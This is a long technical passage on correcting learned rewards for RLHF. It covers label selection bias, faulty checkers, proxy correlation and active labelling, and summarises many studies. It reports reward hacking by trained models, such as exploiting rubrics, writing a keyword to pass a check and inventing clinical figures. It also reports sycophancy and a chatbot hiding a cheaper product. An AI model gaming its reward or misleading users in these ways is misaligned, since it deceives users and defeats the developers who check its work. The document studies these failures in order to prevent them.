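Approval is a useful guide here, with a true weight of 1.25. But among the outcomes the developer sees, disapproved advice does better than approved advice, so the fitted weight is −0.98. The correction would therefore lower the reward for answers people like instead of raising it. Collecting ten times as many outcomes in the same way would only make the developer more confident in the wrong weight.

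The size of the error follows from how much likelier the developer is to see the outcome of a correct answer than of a wrong one. Call this ratio k. Selection adds log k to the log-odds that an answer is correct, so

error in the weight on approval = log k for approved answers − log k for disapproved answers

For approved answers, k is 1. For disapproved answers, users followed 40% of the correct ones and 4.3% of the wrong ones, so k is 9.3 and the error is −2.2.

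Under the formula, selection can also leave the weight on approval correct. Suppose the developer asks users a month later whether the repair worked, and those whose machine is still broken are three times as likely to reply, whatever they thought of the advice at first. Then k is 1/3 both for users who approved at first and for those who didn't, so the errors cancel and the weight on approval is right, provided the same ratio holds in every situation. The estimated chance of success is still too low everywhere. If people who approved at first are too embarrassed to report a failure, k differs between the groups and the weight is wrong again.

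Delay can cause selection too. Take 100 questions of the form "Will this happen by the end of the year?", where 30 of the events will happen, spread evenly over the year. At the end of June, 15 questions have resolved, all as "yes", because a "no" can't be final before December. A model trained on those 15 would learn to answer "yes" every time. *Outcome-based Reinforcement Learning to Predict the Future* (Turtel, Franklin and colleagues, 2025), a study of Polymarket questions, dealt with this in its test set by keeping only questions whose original closing date had already passed.

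*FutureWorld* (Han, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) faced a related problem with live forecasts. Each evening, the models answered 500 questions about the following day. A day later, the system looked up the results and trained the models on their stored answers. On average, 36% of the questions had no usable result by then, because the source published late or the event was postponed or cancelled, and the system dropped them. The models still improved over eight days, but they learned only from events whose results were available on time, which may differ from the rest.

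An assistant can also influence which outcomes people see. Liang and colleagues give an example in which a customer needed a dishwasher with adjustable racks. Two dishwashers had them, one at $950 and one at $770. The chatbot trained with hindsight described the $950 one as the only suitable choice. The customer bought it and would have found that the racks adjusted, so the feedback would have been good, though the true utility was only 0.81. In this version of the method, customers learned about the product they bought but not about the others, so the chatbot received no penalty for concealing a better option.

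### Requests for labels that go unanswered

When outcomes are missing, a developer may request more of them, particularly where the model is least certain. *Active learning with biased non-response to label requests* (Robinson, Tax and colleagues, 2023) explains how this can backfire. Every unanswered request leaves the developer with fewer labels. If some kinds of request go unanswered more often than others, the labels are also unbalanced, and the model stays uncertain about the cases where people don't respond. A rule that selects uncertain cases will then keep selecting these.

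Their example is a video service that wants to predict how long people will watch each video but can observe this only after a click. The model is most uncertain about videos that few people click on, and promoting them to collect more data mostly produces more non-clicks. If 2% of people respond to one kind of request and 50% to another, getting one label takes an average of 50 requests of the first kind or two of the second.

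Robinson and colleagues found that biased non-response particularly harmed the model's performance. They propose estimating the chance of a response and using that estimate when choosing what to ask about. This reduced the harm in many of their experiments and substantially improved a model of purchases on a real shopping site, though some combinations of data and selection rule still performed badly.

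The method wastes fewer requests, but it can't recover the labels of people who never answer. Those missing labels may matter more for a correction than efficiency does. If users who took bad advice are the least likely to respond, a rule that favours people likely to respond will collect evidence mostly from satisfied users. The developer may have to get the missing outcomes another way, such as by paying an expert to check the answers.

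### When the check is wrong

A correction cannot detect that a verified label is false. If an expert marks a correct answer as wrong, the fitting procedure counts this as another case where approval failed and adjusts the weights.

If the errors are random, their effect is easy to calculate. Let ρ⁺ be the share of wrong answers that the check accepts and ρ⁻ the share of correct answers that it rejects. Then

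recorded share correct = ρ⁺ + (1 − ρ⁺ − ρ⁻) × true share correct

In the earlier example, 90% of approved answers and 30% of disapproved ones were correct when the user stated no belief. If 10% of correct answers and 10% of incorrect ones were mislabeled at random, the developer would record 82% and 34% as correct, and the weight on approval would be 2.2 instead of 3.0. Random errors make approval look less informative, but they don't reverse the sign of its weight unless the two error rates add up to more than 100%. A developer who knows the error rates can recover the true figures. For approved answers, the calculation is (0.82 − 0.10) / 0.80 = 0.90.

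Errors that raters and checkers share are worse. Suppose the same answers persuade both the expert and the raters. Among answers that echo the user's belief, the expert passes half of the wrong answers that raters approved but only 5% of those they disapproved. The shares recorded as correct are then 72.5% and 43%, and the weight is 1.25 instead of 0.2. The correction would restore much of the trust in approval that it was meant to remove.

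*Checking the Checkers* (Gupta and Joshi, 2026) reviewed 58 studies of faulty automatic checks and similarly concluded that, when a model is trained directly on such checks, the kind of error matters more than how often it occurs. In one study, flipping the reward on 40% of mathematics questions reduced a model's final score only from 76% to 72%, although another model collapsed when 30% were flipped. By contrast, a model trained with a check that wrongly accepted any answer containing the word "python" got 0.6% of answers right, compared with 86% with a sound check, because it had learned to write the word instead of solving the problem.

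The review also shows how common errors are in labels that developers usually treat as the truth. Rule-based checkers of mathematical answers mostly err by rejecting correct ones, often because of notation. In an audit of 226,000 rejected answers, 38.5% were correct. Software tests more often err by accepting wrong code. On 28.5% of the tasks sampled from SWE-bench Verified, a widely used programming benchmark, an attacker could find a program change that passed all the tests but was known to be wrong.

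### Rubrics and the answers that satisfy them

An AI judge that checks answers against a rubric, a written list of criteria, can also be wrong. In *Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning*, Mahmoud, Rezaei and colleagues (2026) measured what happens to such checks during training. They trained a 7-billion-parameter model on medical and science questions, using either a weak judge, GPT-4o-mini, or a stronger one, GPT-OSS-120B. Three even more capable models from different companies then judged the same answers against the same rubrics.

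Every 25 training steps, the researchers took the criteria that the checker had just begun to credit and measured the share that all three judges rejected. With the weak checker, this share rose during training from 39% to 65% on medical questions and from 63% to 75% on science questions. With the stronger checker, it stayed between 15% and 28% and showed no upward trend. On a separate medical benchmark, the model trained with the weak checker peaked at step 200 and then lost a quarter of its gain, while the model trained with the stronger checker kept improving.

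Before training, the weak checker had agreed with the panel's majority on 83% of medical criteria, which might have reassured a developer who tested it then. It typically erred by crediting answers that met only part of a criterion, implied the required point without stating it, or discussed the right topic without making the point. Such a checker would most often mislabel the kinds of answers that training produces most. The three judges can be wrong too, since they agree with human experts only about as well as the experts agree with one another.

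The stronger checker didn't solve every problem. Even when it guided training, judges who used the rubric preferred the trained model, but judges without the rubric preferred the original. The trained model's answers were more complete but less accurate and less concise. The rubrics mostly rewarded including particular points, so an answer could gain by covering more of them and lose little for adding false claims. If a developer recorded these scores as verified labels, y would record whether an answer covers the listed points, and the correction would learn to predict that.

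### When the expert is wrong and the model is right

*TheoPhysEval* (Chandra, Mahajan and colleagues, 2026) collected 50 unpublished research problems in theoretical physics from specialists who had worked out the answers. The best AI agent, GPT-6 Astra, solved 49 of them, but its score was lower at first because several of its answers differed from the specialists'. When the researchers went back to the specialists, they found subtle errors in the original solutions, and the agent's answer matched the corrected solution each time.

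Mistakes like these matter more as models improve. Suppose that 5% of the reference answers are wrong, so correct answers to those questions are marked wrong, and that the check rejects every wrong answer. If a model is right half the time, about 5% of the answers marked wrong are really correct, but this rises to 71% if the model is right 98% of the time. A correction fitted to the more accurate model's recorded failures would mostly learn where the experts make mistakes, and would steer the model towards repeating them.

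Chandra and colleagues caught the errors because they re-examined the answers the key had rejected. For most other kinds of question, rechecking only the rejected answers would raise the score without revealing any wrong answers the first check had accepted. To estimate both error rates, a developer also needs a second, independent check on some of the accepted answers.

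## Why can the correction fail where no answer was checked?

Better checks solve the problems in the last section only for the kinds of answers that somebody checks. For other kinds, a correction depends on an assumption about how raters' errors carry over from the checked kinds to the unchecked ones, and we can't test that assumption with the existing labels.

### Two corrections that fit the same labels

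Suppose a developer has verified labels for factual questions, such as which planet is hottest, but none for personal advice, such as whether to break off contact with a sister after a quarrel. Personal advice is then an unprobed region, a kind of answer with no verified labels.

Let d be 1 for an answer that gives personal advice and 0 for an answer to a factual question. The developer can extend the earlier regression with two terms, b₄d and b₅(a × d). When the user states no belief, the weight on approval is b₁ for factual answers and b₁ + b₅ for advice. Here are two possible corrections:

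| Correction | Weight on approval, factual answers | Weight on approval, advice |
|---|---|---|
| A (b₅ = 0) | 3.0 | 3.0 |
| B (b₅ = −4) | 3.0 | −1.0 |

A and B make identical predictions for every labelled answer, because d is 0 for each of those answers. They also score the same on any factual questions held back for testing. But at β = 1, training on A multiplies the odds of approved advice over disapproved advice by about 20, while training on B divides them by 2.7.

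Fitting the model produces no warning. Because a × d is zero for every labelled answer, the labels never change b₅, which stays at its starting value, usually zero. Leaving d out of the model has the same effect. Either way, the developer ends up with A, and so assumes that people judge advice as reliably as they judge facts. That may be wrong, since people can approve of advice because it supports their side. A neural network may produce some other value for advice, but the labels don't determine that value either. Ten thousand more factual labels would make the estimate of 3.0 more precise but would not help estimate b₅.

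Skalse, Farrugia-Roberts and colleagues (2022), in *Invariance in Policy Optimisation and Partial Identifiability in Reward Learning*, give a general condition for when this kind of ambiguity matters. They assume unlimited data, so whatever ambiguity remains doesn't come from a small sample. Let f be the process that turns a reward into data and g the process that turns it into a trained model. The ambiguity is harmless if

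f(R₁) = f(R₂) implies g(R₁) = g(R₂)

for any two rewards R₁ and R₂. In other words, rewards that the data can't tell apart must all lead to the same model.

Factual labels determine neither b₄ nor b₅. Because b₄ adds the same amount to the score of every answer to a given request for advice, its value doesn't affect the trained model, but the value of b₅ changes which advice scores highest. Skalse and colleagues also prove that anything computed from a source of data is at least as ambiguous as the source. A better fitting method therefore can't recover b₅ from factual labels without adding an assumption.

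The same difficulty arises when an AI model has information that its checkers lack. *Eliciting latent knowledge*, a 2021 report from the nonprofit Alignment Research Center, describes a hypothetical model that predicts what a camera will record. The model's internal state may contain the fact that somebody has tampered with the camera, which nobody could learn from the footage. If people train the model to answer questions about cases they can judge correctly, it might learn to report what happened or to predict what a person watching the footage would conclude. Both approaches give the same answers when the footage is accurate, so labels from those cases fit both. The answers differ only when the footage is misleading.

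### How training enlarges a fault that the labels missed

A wrong correction can matter even if it affects only answers that the base model rarely gives, because training can make those answers common. Suppose 1% of the base model's answers are bad, and the corrected reward scores them 1 point above the rest. At β = 5, training multiplies the odds of a bad answer by e⁵, or about 148, so bad answers make up 60% of the trained model's output. By the earlier label count, a random sample of 100 labeled answers from the base model has a 37% chance of containing no bad ones, in which case the developer would find no fault in the reward.

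*CriticHack* (2026) reports that robots trained on a learned reward acted on the wrong object more and more often, both in simulation and on a physical robot, even though the reward passed the usual checks. The rewards came from models that score how well a robot is doing a task from images. Developers commonly trust such a reward if it separates successes from failures and if the robot succeeds more often as training goes on. Most of the untrained robot's failures made little progress and scored low, but handling the wrong object looked like progress and scored higher. Training turned some of the low-scoring failures into successes and others into wrong-object failures.

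In that case, the scores the reward gave to the untrained robot's failures already showed the fault and predicted where training would make things worse. This check works less well when the kind of failure the reward overrates is too rare to appear among them. The researchers also removed the effect without labels, by rescoring each attempt on images in which the objects not named in the instruction were back in place.

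### When a good proxy stops being one

*Correlated Proxies* (Laidlaw, Singhal and Dragan, 2024) defines this pattern formally. A reward is a correlated proxy if it has a positive correlation, r, with the true reward over the base model's behavior. Reward hacking occurs when a model trained on the proxy earns less true reward than the base model. A correlated proxy can still be wildly wrong about things the base model almost never does.

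In an example with invented numbers, 60% of the base model's answers are correct, and the proxy gives them a reward of 1. Another 39% are wrong and get 0. The last 1% are wrong but very persuasive, and get 2. The true reward is 1 for a correct answer and 0 for a wrong one.

| Pressure β | Correct | Wrong but persuasive | Correlation of proxy and truth |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 (base model) | 60% | 1% | 0.92 |
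| 1 | 78% | 4% | 0.63 |
| 2 | 83% | 10% | −0.15 |
| 3 | 73% | 24% | −0.78 |
| 5 | 29% | 71% | −0.99 |

Most developers would find a correlation of 0.92 reassuring, and weak training does raise accuracy by removing the ordinary mistakes. As β increases, average true reward changes at a rate equal to the covariance between the proxy and true reward over the current model's answers, the same kind of covariance that explained sycophancy earlier. Accuracy therefore peaks where this covariance falls to zero, just below β = 2. It drops below the base model's 60% a little before β = 4, which is where reward hacking begins under the definition above.

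Laidlaw and colleagues also prove a lower limit on the gain in true reward:

true gain / σ_true ≥ (1/r) × [ proxy gain / σ_proxy − √((1 − r²) × χ²) ]

Gains are measured from the base model, and each σ is the standard deviation of the corresponding reward over the base model's answers. The χ² divergence is the average of π/π_0 − 1 over the trained model's answers. It becomes very large when the trained model often gives answers that were rare under the base model. In the example with β = 1, the formula guarantees that accuracy rises by at least 14 points, and the actual rise is 18. At β = 5, the right-hand side is negative, so the formula doesn't guarantee any gain.

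This suggests penalising the χ² divergence instead of the usual KL divergence. KL grows only in proportion to the logarithm of π/π_0, so a model can make a rare answer very common and incur only a modest penalty. In a language model experiment that used a larger reward model as the true reward, the base model scored 16.37. Training with no penalty lowered the score to 9.16. The best KL penalty raised it to 16.81 and the best χ² penalty to 16.94.

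The choice of what to compare mattered more in tasks with many steps. In a simulation of insulin dosing, penalising changes in the situations the patient reached improved on the base policy. Penalising changes in the dose chosen at each step did not, because slightly smaller doses led to dangerous blood sugar levels over time. The two penalties are the same for a single reply to a single prompt, but they would differ for an assistant that holds long conversations or uses tools.

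Staying close to the base model limits the damage in regions that nobody has checked, but the developer still has to decide how close. The theorem suggests a penalty proportional to √(1 − r²), and estimating r takes verified labels. In the example above, a sample that missed the persuasive 1% would show perfect agreement between proxy and truth, so the estimate of r would be 1 and the recommended penalty would be zero. The scores reported for each method also use whichever penalty strength gave the highest true reward, which a developer without many labels couldn't identify.

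### A bound on the loss

Dandapanthula, Sadhuka and colleagues (2026), in *How to post-train on a surrogate*, study the whole procedure: label some answers, use them to correct a judge, then train on the corrected reward, r. (From here on, r is this reward and no longer a correlation.) Write h for the true reward and ρ for the distribution from which the developer draws answers to label. Their main theorem is

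loss ≤ (β/2) × C × Var_ρ(h − r)

The loss is how far the model falls short of one trained on the truth at the same pressure, when both are penalized in the same way for leaving the base model.

The last factor is the variance of the error that remains in the corrected reward, measured over the kinds of answer that were eligible for labelling. It is therefore zero if the reward is too high by the same amount everywhere.

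The coverage factor C depends on the models that would be trained at each point as the reward moves gradually from r to h. It is the largest ratio, over all these models and all answers, of the probability that the model gives the answer to the probability that ρ selects it. The proof adds up the loss along this path. At each point, the loss grows with the variance of the error over that model's answers, and this variance is at most C times the variance over labelled answers.

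Suppose that in the earlier case, where 1% of answers are bad and β = 5, the judge scores bad answers +1 when their true reward is −1, and correctly scores all other answers 0. With labels drawn from the base model, the remaining error is only 0.04, but C is 60, because bad answers make up 60% of the trained model's answers and only 1% of the labeled ones. The bound is about 5.9 and the actual loss about 1.0. If half the labels went to bad answers instead, C would be 2. The same uncorrected fault would then produce an error of 1.0, which is too large to miss, so the developer could remove the fault.

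If the model can give an answer that ρ never selects, C is infinite and the bound gives no guarantee. The developer with factual labels and no labels for advice has this problem. The theorem holds for any way of fitting the correction, which suggests that the remedy is a better choice of what to label.

### Labelling what training might favour

The developer can't compute C directly, because it depends on the unknown truth. Dandapanthula and colleagues instead assume that the truth and the corrected reward both lie within a set distance of the judge. For each answer, they find the highest probability it could have after training on any reward within that distance. Their method, envelope sampling, picks answers to label in proportion to these maximum probabilities, which makes the worst-case C as small as possible.

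The calculation needs only the model trained on the uncorrected judge, π_j. If that model gives an answer with probability p, the answer's maximum probability is

p / (p + (1 − p) × e^(−βσ))

where σ is the largest error the assumption allows for that answer. With βσ = 3, an answer with p = 60% rises to 97% and one with p = 1% rises to 17%. The common answer was 60 times as likely as the rare one, and after this step it is only about 6 times as likely to get a label. In practice the developer draws answers from π_j and keeps each with a chance that is higher for rarer answers. The rule differs from choosing answers that a model is uncertain about, because a reward can be confidently wrong about an answer that training will favour.

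A simplified model shows how much labelling envelope sampling could save. There is one good answer and K bad ones, and the bad answers together make up a share ε of the base model's output. The judge overrates every bad answer, and each label corrects only the answer it belongs to. The correction then needs roughly (K/ε) log K labels if they are drawn from the base model, but only roughly K log K with envelope sampling. No other sampling rule can improve on envelope sampling by more than a constant factor.

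With K = 100 and ε = 1%, collecting every bad answer from the base model would take about 52,000 labels on average. If β is large, about 1,500 envelope labels would be enough with 95% certainty. Both numbers are high because labelling one answer doesn't help correct similar ones. If the bad answers shared a feature, a regression that recognised it could repair them all from a few dozen labels.

Envelope sampling also saves fewer labels when many rare answers are harmless. It can't tell a harmless rare answer from a harmful one until someone labels it, so it spreads the labels over both. In a simulation with four equally overrated bad answers and one good answer, 16 labels removed most of the loss. With 13 good answers, 16 labels didn't help, but 64 were enough. A language model has an enormous number of rare answers, so the method caps how much extra weight an answer can get for being rare.

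The assumption that the truth lies near the judge is harder to deal with. Dandapanthula and colleagues say that developers typically can't verify it. They suggest a distance of about the typical gap between judge and truth over π_j's answers, but estimating that gap requires labels for those same answers. The method also covers only answers to prompts the developer supplies. If those prompts are all factual, envelope sampling will find rare and dangerous factual answers but no advice.

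### Eight labels for clinical notes

In the first of two experiments, Qwen3-4B, a model with 4 billion parameters, wrote clinical notes from transcripts of doctors' appointments. A larger model, Qwen3-8B, judged each note for completeness, giving up to 2 points for each of nine elements, such as the patient's symptoms, vital signs and treatment plan. The judge could reward invented details. It gave full marks to a note that listed a blood pressure of 120/80, a heart rate of 72 and several other figures, although the doctor in the transcript had said only that the patient's vital signs looked completely normal.

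A third model, GPT-5.6 Terra, stood in for ground truth by rating each note's quality from 0 to 1 and counting invented figures. The researchers took eight rated notes, drawn either from the base model or by envelope sampling, and had another model, GPT-5.6 Sol, rewrite the judge's criteria to fix the disagreements it found. They then trained the note-writer against each rewritten judge for up to 128 updates and repeated the process three times.

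| Model | Notes with three or more invented vital signs | Quality |
|---|---|---|
| Before training | 1.6% | 0.651 |
| Trained, labels from the base model | 19.8% | 0.563 |
| Trained, labels from envelope sampling | 1.0% | 0.658 |

Both trained models scored higher on the original judge's measure of completeness, so a developer who watched only that score would have approved both. The result went in the same direction in all three repetitions, but its size is uncertain. One repetition supplied 26 of the 38 notes behind the 19.8%, and the 95% interval runs from 4.7% to 42.2%. After only 32 updates, the two methods did not differ. The small gain in quality over the untrained model is well within the noise.

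The rewritten criteria don't fully fit the explanation that base-model labels missed the fault. In the repetition whose criteria the researchers print in full, the version based on base-model labels already includes the rule that "vitals normal" doesn't justify inventing individual readings. The two versions differed mainly in the severity of the penalty. Any invented set of readings scored zero under the criteria from envelope labels, while the criteria from base-model labels only capped or reduced the score for that element. In this case, eight examples of typical notes were enough to suggest the right rule, but not how strictly to apply it.

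The researchers also tried a simpler method that did just as well. They labelled notes taken directly from the model trained on the uncorrected judge, without the envelope's extra weight on rare answers. After 64 updates, three or more invented vital signs appeared in 1 of 192 notes with this method, 4 with envelope sampling and 29 with base-model labels. Most of the benefit therefore came from labelling the notes that training on the judge produces.

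An earlier run with different models had a similar outcome. The rate of such notes was 17.4% with base-model labels and 0.2% with envelope labels, though this run had only one repetition. In both runs a language model stood in for physicians. Counting invented numbers against a transcript is fairly objective, but the quality ratings are a stronger judge's opinions, and they would miss any flaw that both the judge and the model that rewrote the criteria overlook.

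### A two-answer test of sycophancy

The second experiment removes most of these uncertainties by making the task very small. Qwen3.8-27B answered 58 trivia questions after a user had tentatively suggested a wrong answer. It could choose only the correct answer or the user's. The researchers gave the model a factual passage containing the answer, so the model was wrong 3.1% of the time. The judge was the same model with instructions to reward agreement. With only two possible answers, the researchers could calculate the effect of training exactly, so they didn't train anything.

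At β = 4, training on the uncorrected judge would raise the error rate to 37.7%. Each label replaced the judge's score for one answer with the true score. With 256 labels on answers drawn from the base model, the error rate was still 33.5%, because 97% of those answers were correct. With 256 envelope labels, about half of them on wrong answers, the error rate fell to 2.1%. With labels on answers from the judge-trained model, it fell to 4.8%.

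A developer would save less than these figures suggest. There were only 116 answers to label, so many of the 256 labels were repeats, and nobody would pay an expert to check the same answer twice. After 58 distinct answers were labelled, the error rate was 36.9% with base-model sampling and 19.4% with envelope sampling. Labelling all 116 cut it to 0.06% under every method.

The rule for using the labels also discarded information. When a question has two possible answers and a check shows that one is correct, the other must be wrong, but the experiment left the wrong answer's score unchanged. With that inference, one label per question would have repaired the judge completely, whichever answer was labeled. The experiment clearly shows that labels for good answers can leave the scores of bad ones uncorrected. It is weaker evidence about questions with thousands of possible wrong answers, or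 about cases where the correct answer to one question doesn't reveal what is wrong with another.

### Relabelling after each round of training

To reach answers that the base model rarely gives, developers commonly train the model, collect new labels on its answers, refit the reward and train again. *Reward Model Overoptimisation in Iterated RLHF* (Wolf, Kirk and Musolesi, 2025) tested four such rounds on a model with 410 million parameters. A reward model with 7 billion parameters supplied the "true" preferences between answers to 1,000 instructions per round, and much smaller reward models learned from them.

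The gap between the learned reward and the true reward narrowed with each round. In the first round, true reward collapsed below zero once the model had moved far from the base model. By the fourth round, it stayed positive at the same distance. Improvement levelled off after about three rounds, and some overoptimisation remained after four.

Keeping all the labels from earlier rounds worked best, partly because it gave the reward model more data. But fitting only the newest labels kept the amount of data constant and still did much better than a single round, so fresh labels helped even without more data.

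Restarting from the base model each round was the safest choice. When training instead continued from the latest model, the model failed to recover from early overoptimisation, and its average true reward never rose above zero in the last two rounds. A developer who finds a fault in the reward late may have to correct it and also discard the trained model.

The labels in this study came from the same reward model that defined the truth. If a developer collected new approval ratings instead, every round of ratings would contain the raters' misconceptions again. The method is sound with verified outcomes, but slow. If outcomes take eight weeks to arrive, four rounds take most of a year.

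Labels on the latest model's answers can also miss errors in the reward. If the reward scores a kind of good answer too low, training makes that answer rare, and the new labels will hardly ever include it. Dandapanthula and colleagues found a related problem in a simulation where the judge overrated four bad answers by different amounts. The trained model mostly gave the most overrated one, so labelling its output corrected that answer's score but left most of the loss, while 64 envelope labels removed nearly all of the loss. Further rounds would presumably expose the other three answers in turn, but each round would require another training run.

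### Reweighting the labels already collected

Ackermann, Ishida and Sugiyama (2025), in *Off-Policy Corrected Reward Modeling for Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, try to get the benefit of new labels without collecting any. They refit the reward model on the old comparisons, but count each one according to how likely the current model is to produce the two answers:

weight = [π(chosen) × π(rejected)] / [π_0(chosen) × π_0(rejected)]

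If training made two answers each ten times as common, a comparison between them would count a hundred times as much. With unlimited data, the refitted reward model is the best available fit for the answers that the current model gives. This helps when a reward model is so simple that it can gain accuracy on some answers only by losing it on others.

In the experiments, a larger reward model again supplied the preferences and judged the results. On a task of summarising online posts, a one-billion-parameter model beat the reference summary 62.9% of the time after standard training and 73.6% after three stages of the new method, averaged over three runs. Results also improved for other models and on a chatbot task.

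It isn't clear how much of this came from the reweighting, because at each stage the method also changes the penalty to measure distance from the previous stage's model instead of the base model. In a separate comparison with one run per method, standard training won 59.6% of the time, changing only the penalty won 67.5%, two stages of the full method won 68.6%, and three stages won 71.7%. To keep a few comparisons from dominating, the researchers also raised the weights to the power of 0.001, which made them nearly equal (a weight of 1,000 became 1.007).

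Flattening the weights was reasonable, because otherwise a single label can dominate the fit. In the earlier example, the reward overrates 1% of answers, and β = 5 raises these bad answers to 60% of the output. If verified labels on single answers are weighted the same way, and a sample of 100 contains one bad answer, that answer's label gets a weight of 60 and each of the others gets 0.4. The whole sample is then about as informative as three equally weighted labels. The one label has more influence on the fit than the other 99 together, so if that check was wrong, the correction will be wrong too.

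The formula reweights the losses of labelled examples, so it can't correct for bad answers that are missing from the sample. Ackermann and colleagues note that the method formally requires the original model to give some probability to every answer the new one gives. Language models always meet this condition because they give every possible text at least a tiny probability, but a finite set of labels can't include every possible text. The method also doesn't change which prompts the labels came from, so reweighting factual labels would leave b₅, the coefficient for advice, unchanged.

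A developer who can't get labels for advice can still limit the damage by training less hard on those prompts. At β = 1, a fault that affects 1% of answers and overrates them by 1 point grows to 2.7% of the output, compared with 60% at β = 5. Training less hard also makes real improvements to the advice smaller. *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, a statistical treatment, describes a more selective version, which lowers the reward wherever its estimate is less trustworthy. That requires a measure of trustworthiness that falls in unprobed regions. A regression that leaves out d has no such measure, because it treats an answer about a quarrel with a sister just like an answer about Venus.

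## What can randomly drawn labels show that chosen ones cannot?

A developer who has labelled factual answers but no advice has to suspect that advice might be different before choosing to label some. A random sample will usually include advice even if nobody has thought of it as a separate kind of answer. If one answer in 20 gives personal advice, 200 answers drawn at random from everything the assistant writes will include about ten that do.

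Labelling a random sample also gives an unbiased estimate of the average gap between approval and correctness. Suppose a model trained on approval predicts that 90% of 10,000 answers are correct, when only 78% are. If the error is the verified outcome minus the prediction, the average error is −0.12. Every answer is equally likely to be selected, so on average wrong answers are neither over-represented nor under-represented in the sample. With 200 labels, the estimate of the average error has a standard error of about 2.4 percentage points, which the developer can calculate from the sample itself. The developer doesn't need to know where or why the predictions are wrong.

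Developers can use the same random sample to answer questions they think of later. To check whether approval misleads on long answers, for example, they can pick out the long answers in the sample, which fairly represent all the long answers in the original set. If they had labeled only answers that looked doubtful, the long ones would represent only doubtful-looking long answers. However, a random sample contains few examples of anything rare, as the earlier label counts showed.

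### Weighting each label by its probability

People who would rather choose their labels have a good reply. Chosen labels can also give an unbiased average, provided that every answer has a known labelling probability and none has a probability of zero. The developer averages the predictions for all the answers, then adds the errors found by labelling, each divided by its labelling probability:

estimate = average over all answers of [ f + (y − f) × ξ / π ]

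Here f is the prediction, y is the verified outcome, and π is the labelling probability. ξ is 1 if the developer labels the answer and 0 otherwise, so unlabelled answers contribute only their predictions. If an answer has a 10% labelling probability, it adds ten times its prediction error when labelled and no correction otherwise. The average correction equals the error, so the estimate is right on average however bad the predictions are.

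When π is the same for every answer, this is the prediction-powered inference described earlier, which *Efficient Inference for Noisy LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluation* (2026) proves unbiased at any sample size. *Active Statistical Inference* (Zrnic and Candès, 2024) lets π vary between answers. Most uses in AI evaluation still assume that the choice of what to label doesn't depend on earlier results, according to *Prediction-Powered LLM Ranking with Adaptively Collected Human Feedback* (2026), though a few recent methods allow that dependence.

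Suppose the developer of the 10,000 answers suspects a group of 1,000 and spends half of the 200 labels there.

| Group | Answers | Labels | Mean error | Weight on each labelled error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Suspicious | 1,000 | 100 | −0.60 | 10 |
| The rest | 9,000 | 100 | −0.067 | 90 |

The plain average of the 200 errors is −0.33, which would lower the estimate from 90% to 57%. This is far too low because the suspicious group supplies half the labels but only a tenth of the answers. Collecting 2,000 labels in the same proportions would give 57% again, with a smaller margin of error. The weighted errors in each group add up to about −600. Dividing the total of −1,200 by the 10,000 answers gives −0.12, which lowers the estimate to the correct value of 78%.

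The weights can't correct for a group that the developer never labels. If all 200 labels went to the suspicious group, the weighted estimate would be 84%, because the formula would treat every prediction in the rest as correct. The same thing happens whenever a developer ranks answers by some score and labels only the top 200. If an employee picks out answers that look odd, nobody knows the labelling probabilities, so the developer can't calculate the weights.

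### How much choosing can save

A chosen sample can be unbiased and still be no more precise than a random one. Suppose every error in the example is a wrong answer predicted to be correct, and the developer decides independently whether to label each answer. The even split then has a standard error of 2.4 points, the same as with 200 random labels. The estimate for the suspicious group is more precise, because it uses 100 labels instead of about 20, but the estimate for the rest is less precise, and the two effects cancel.

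Zrnic and Candès show that the estimate is most precise when the labelling probability is proportional to the root mean square of the error, a measure of its typical size. The root mean square is 0.77 in the suspicious group and 0.26 elsewhere, so a suspicious answer should be three times as likely to be labelled as any other. The developer would then expect to label 50 suspicious answers and 150 others, and the estimate would be as precise as one from 250 labels drawn with equal probability.

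Nobody knows the size of the errors in advance, so the method uses the model's uncertainty as a guide. Zrnic and Candès tested it on survey, census and protein data, and measured how many fewer labels it needed for a confidence interval of the same width.

| Quantity estimated | Saving over random labels alone | Saving over random labels with predictions |
|---|---|---|
| Support for Joe Biden's post-election messaging | Over 85% | About 25% |
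| Support for Donald Trump's post-election messaging | Over 70% | About 25% |
| Link between age and income | About 80% | Over 60% |
| Link between two properties of proteins | Over 75% | 20% to 25% |

Most of the saving in the first row comes from using predictions rather than from choosing which labels to collect. Random labeling that would take 100 labels without predictions would take about 20 with them, and choosing the labels would reduce that to about 15. Choosing matters more in the census example, where the corresponding figures are about 100, 50 and 20.

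Later work casts doubt on some of these gains. In *Revisiting Active Sequential Prediction-Powered Mean Estimation*, Sfyraki and Wang (2026) reran the public code for a version that updates its predictions as labels arrive. By default, this version takes half of each labelling probability from the model's uncertainty and half from a constant. When they used only the constant, which amounts to random labelling, the intervals for the election survey became slightly narrower. Results were similar on two other real datasets and a synthetic one.

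In another comparison, the default version performed about as well as a rule that quickly settled on a constant probability. Both beat random labelling with a predictor that was never updated. The improvement in these tests seems to have come from updating the predictor rather than from choosing the labels.

### When the model is confidently wrong

Labelling by uncertainty works badly when the model gives wrong answers high confidence. Suppose a wrong answer has a labelling probability of 0.1% for this reason. If the developer labels it, its error counts 1,000 times and lowers the estimate for all 10,000 answers by 10 points. If the developer doesn't, which is far more likely, the estimate is slightly too high. The average over many repetitions is still right, but a developer normally collects the labels only once.

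Li, Zrnic and Candès (2025), in *Robust Sampling for Active Statistical Inference*, demonstrate the problem on the same election survey. When they trained the predictor on a small dataset, choosing labels by its uncertainty gave less precise estimates than random labelling, and the precision varied much more from one trial to the next. Their remedy is to blend the two rules:

blended probability ∝ (active probability)^(1 − ρ) × (uniform probability)^ρ

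The developer labels purely by uncertainty when ρ = 0 and purely at random when ρ = 1. The method uses early labels to estimate the size of the model's errors, then picks the ρ that should give the most precise result. It also allows for error in those estimates, which moves the blend towards random labelling when there are few early labels.

The blend was at least as precise as either pure rule in nearly all the tests. These included three tasks in which GPT-4o annotated text and stated its own confidence, which was often too high. The method's guarantee holds only with large samples and a good estimate of ρ. The researchers also warn that results are sensitive to how much error the method allows for.

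Zrnic and Candès had already suggested a simpler blend, a weighted average of the two probabilities. If a developer labels 2% of answers and gives random labelling half the weight, every answer has at least a 1% chance of being labelled. A single error then counts at most 100 times and moves the estimate for 10,000 answers by at most 1 point. They also found that labelling by uncertainty could be worse than random labelling when the predictor was trained on only ten examples. When they retrained the predictor after every 100 responses, labelling by uncertainty needed about 30% to 35% fewer labels than random labelling.

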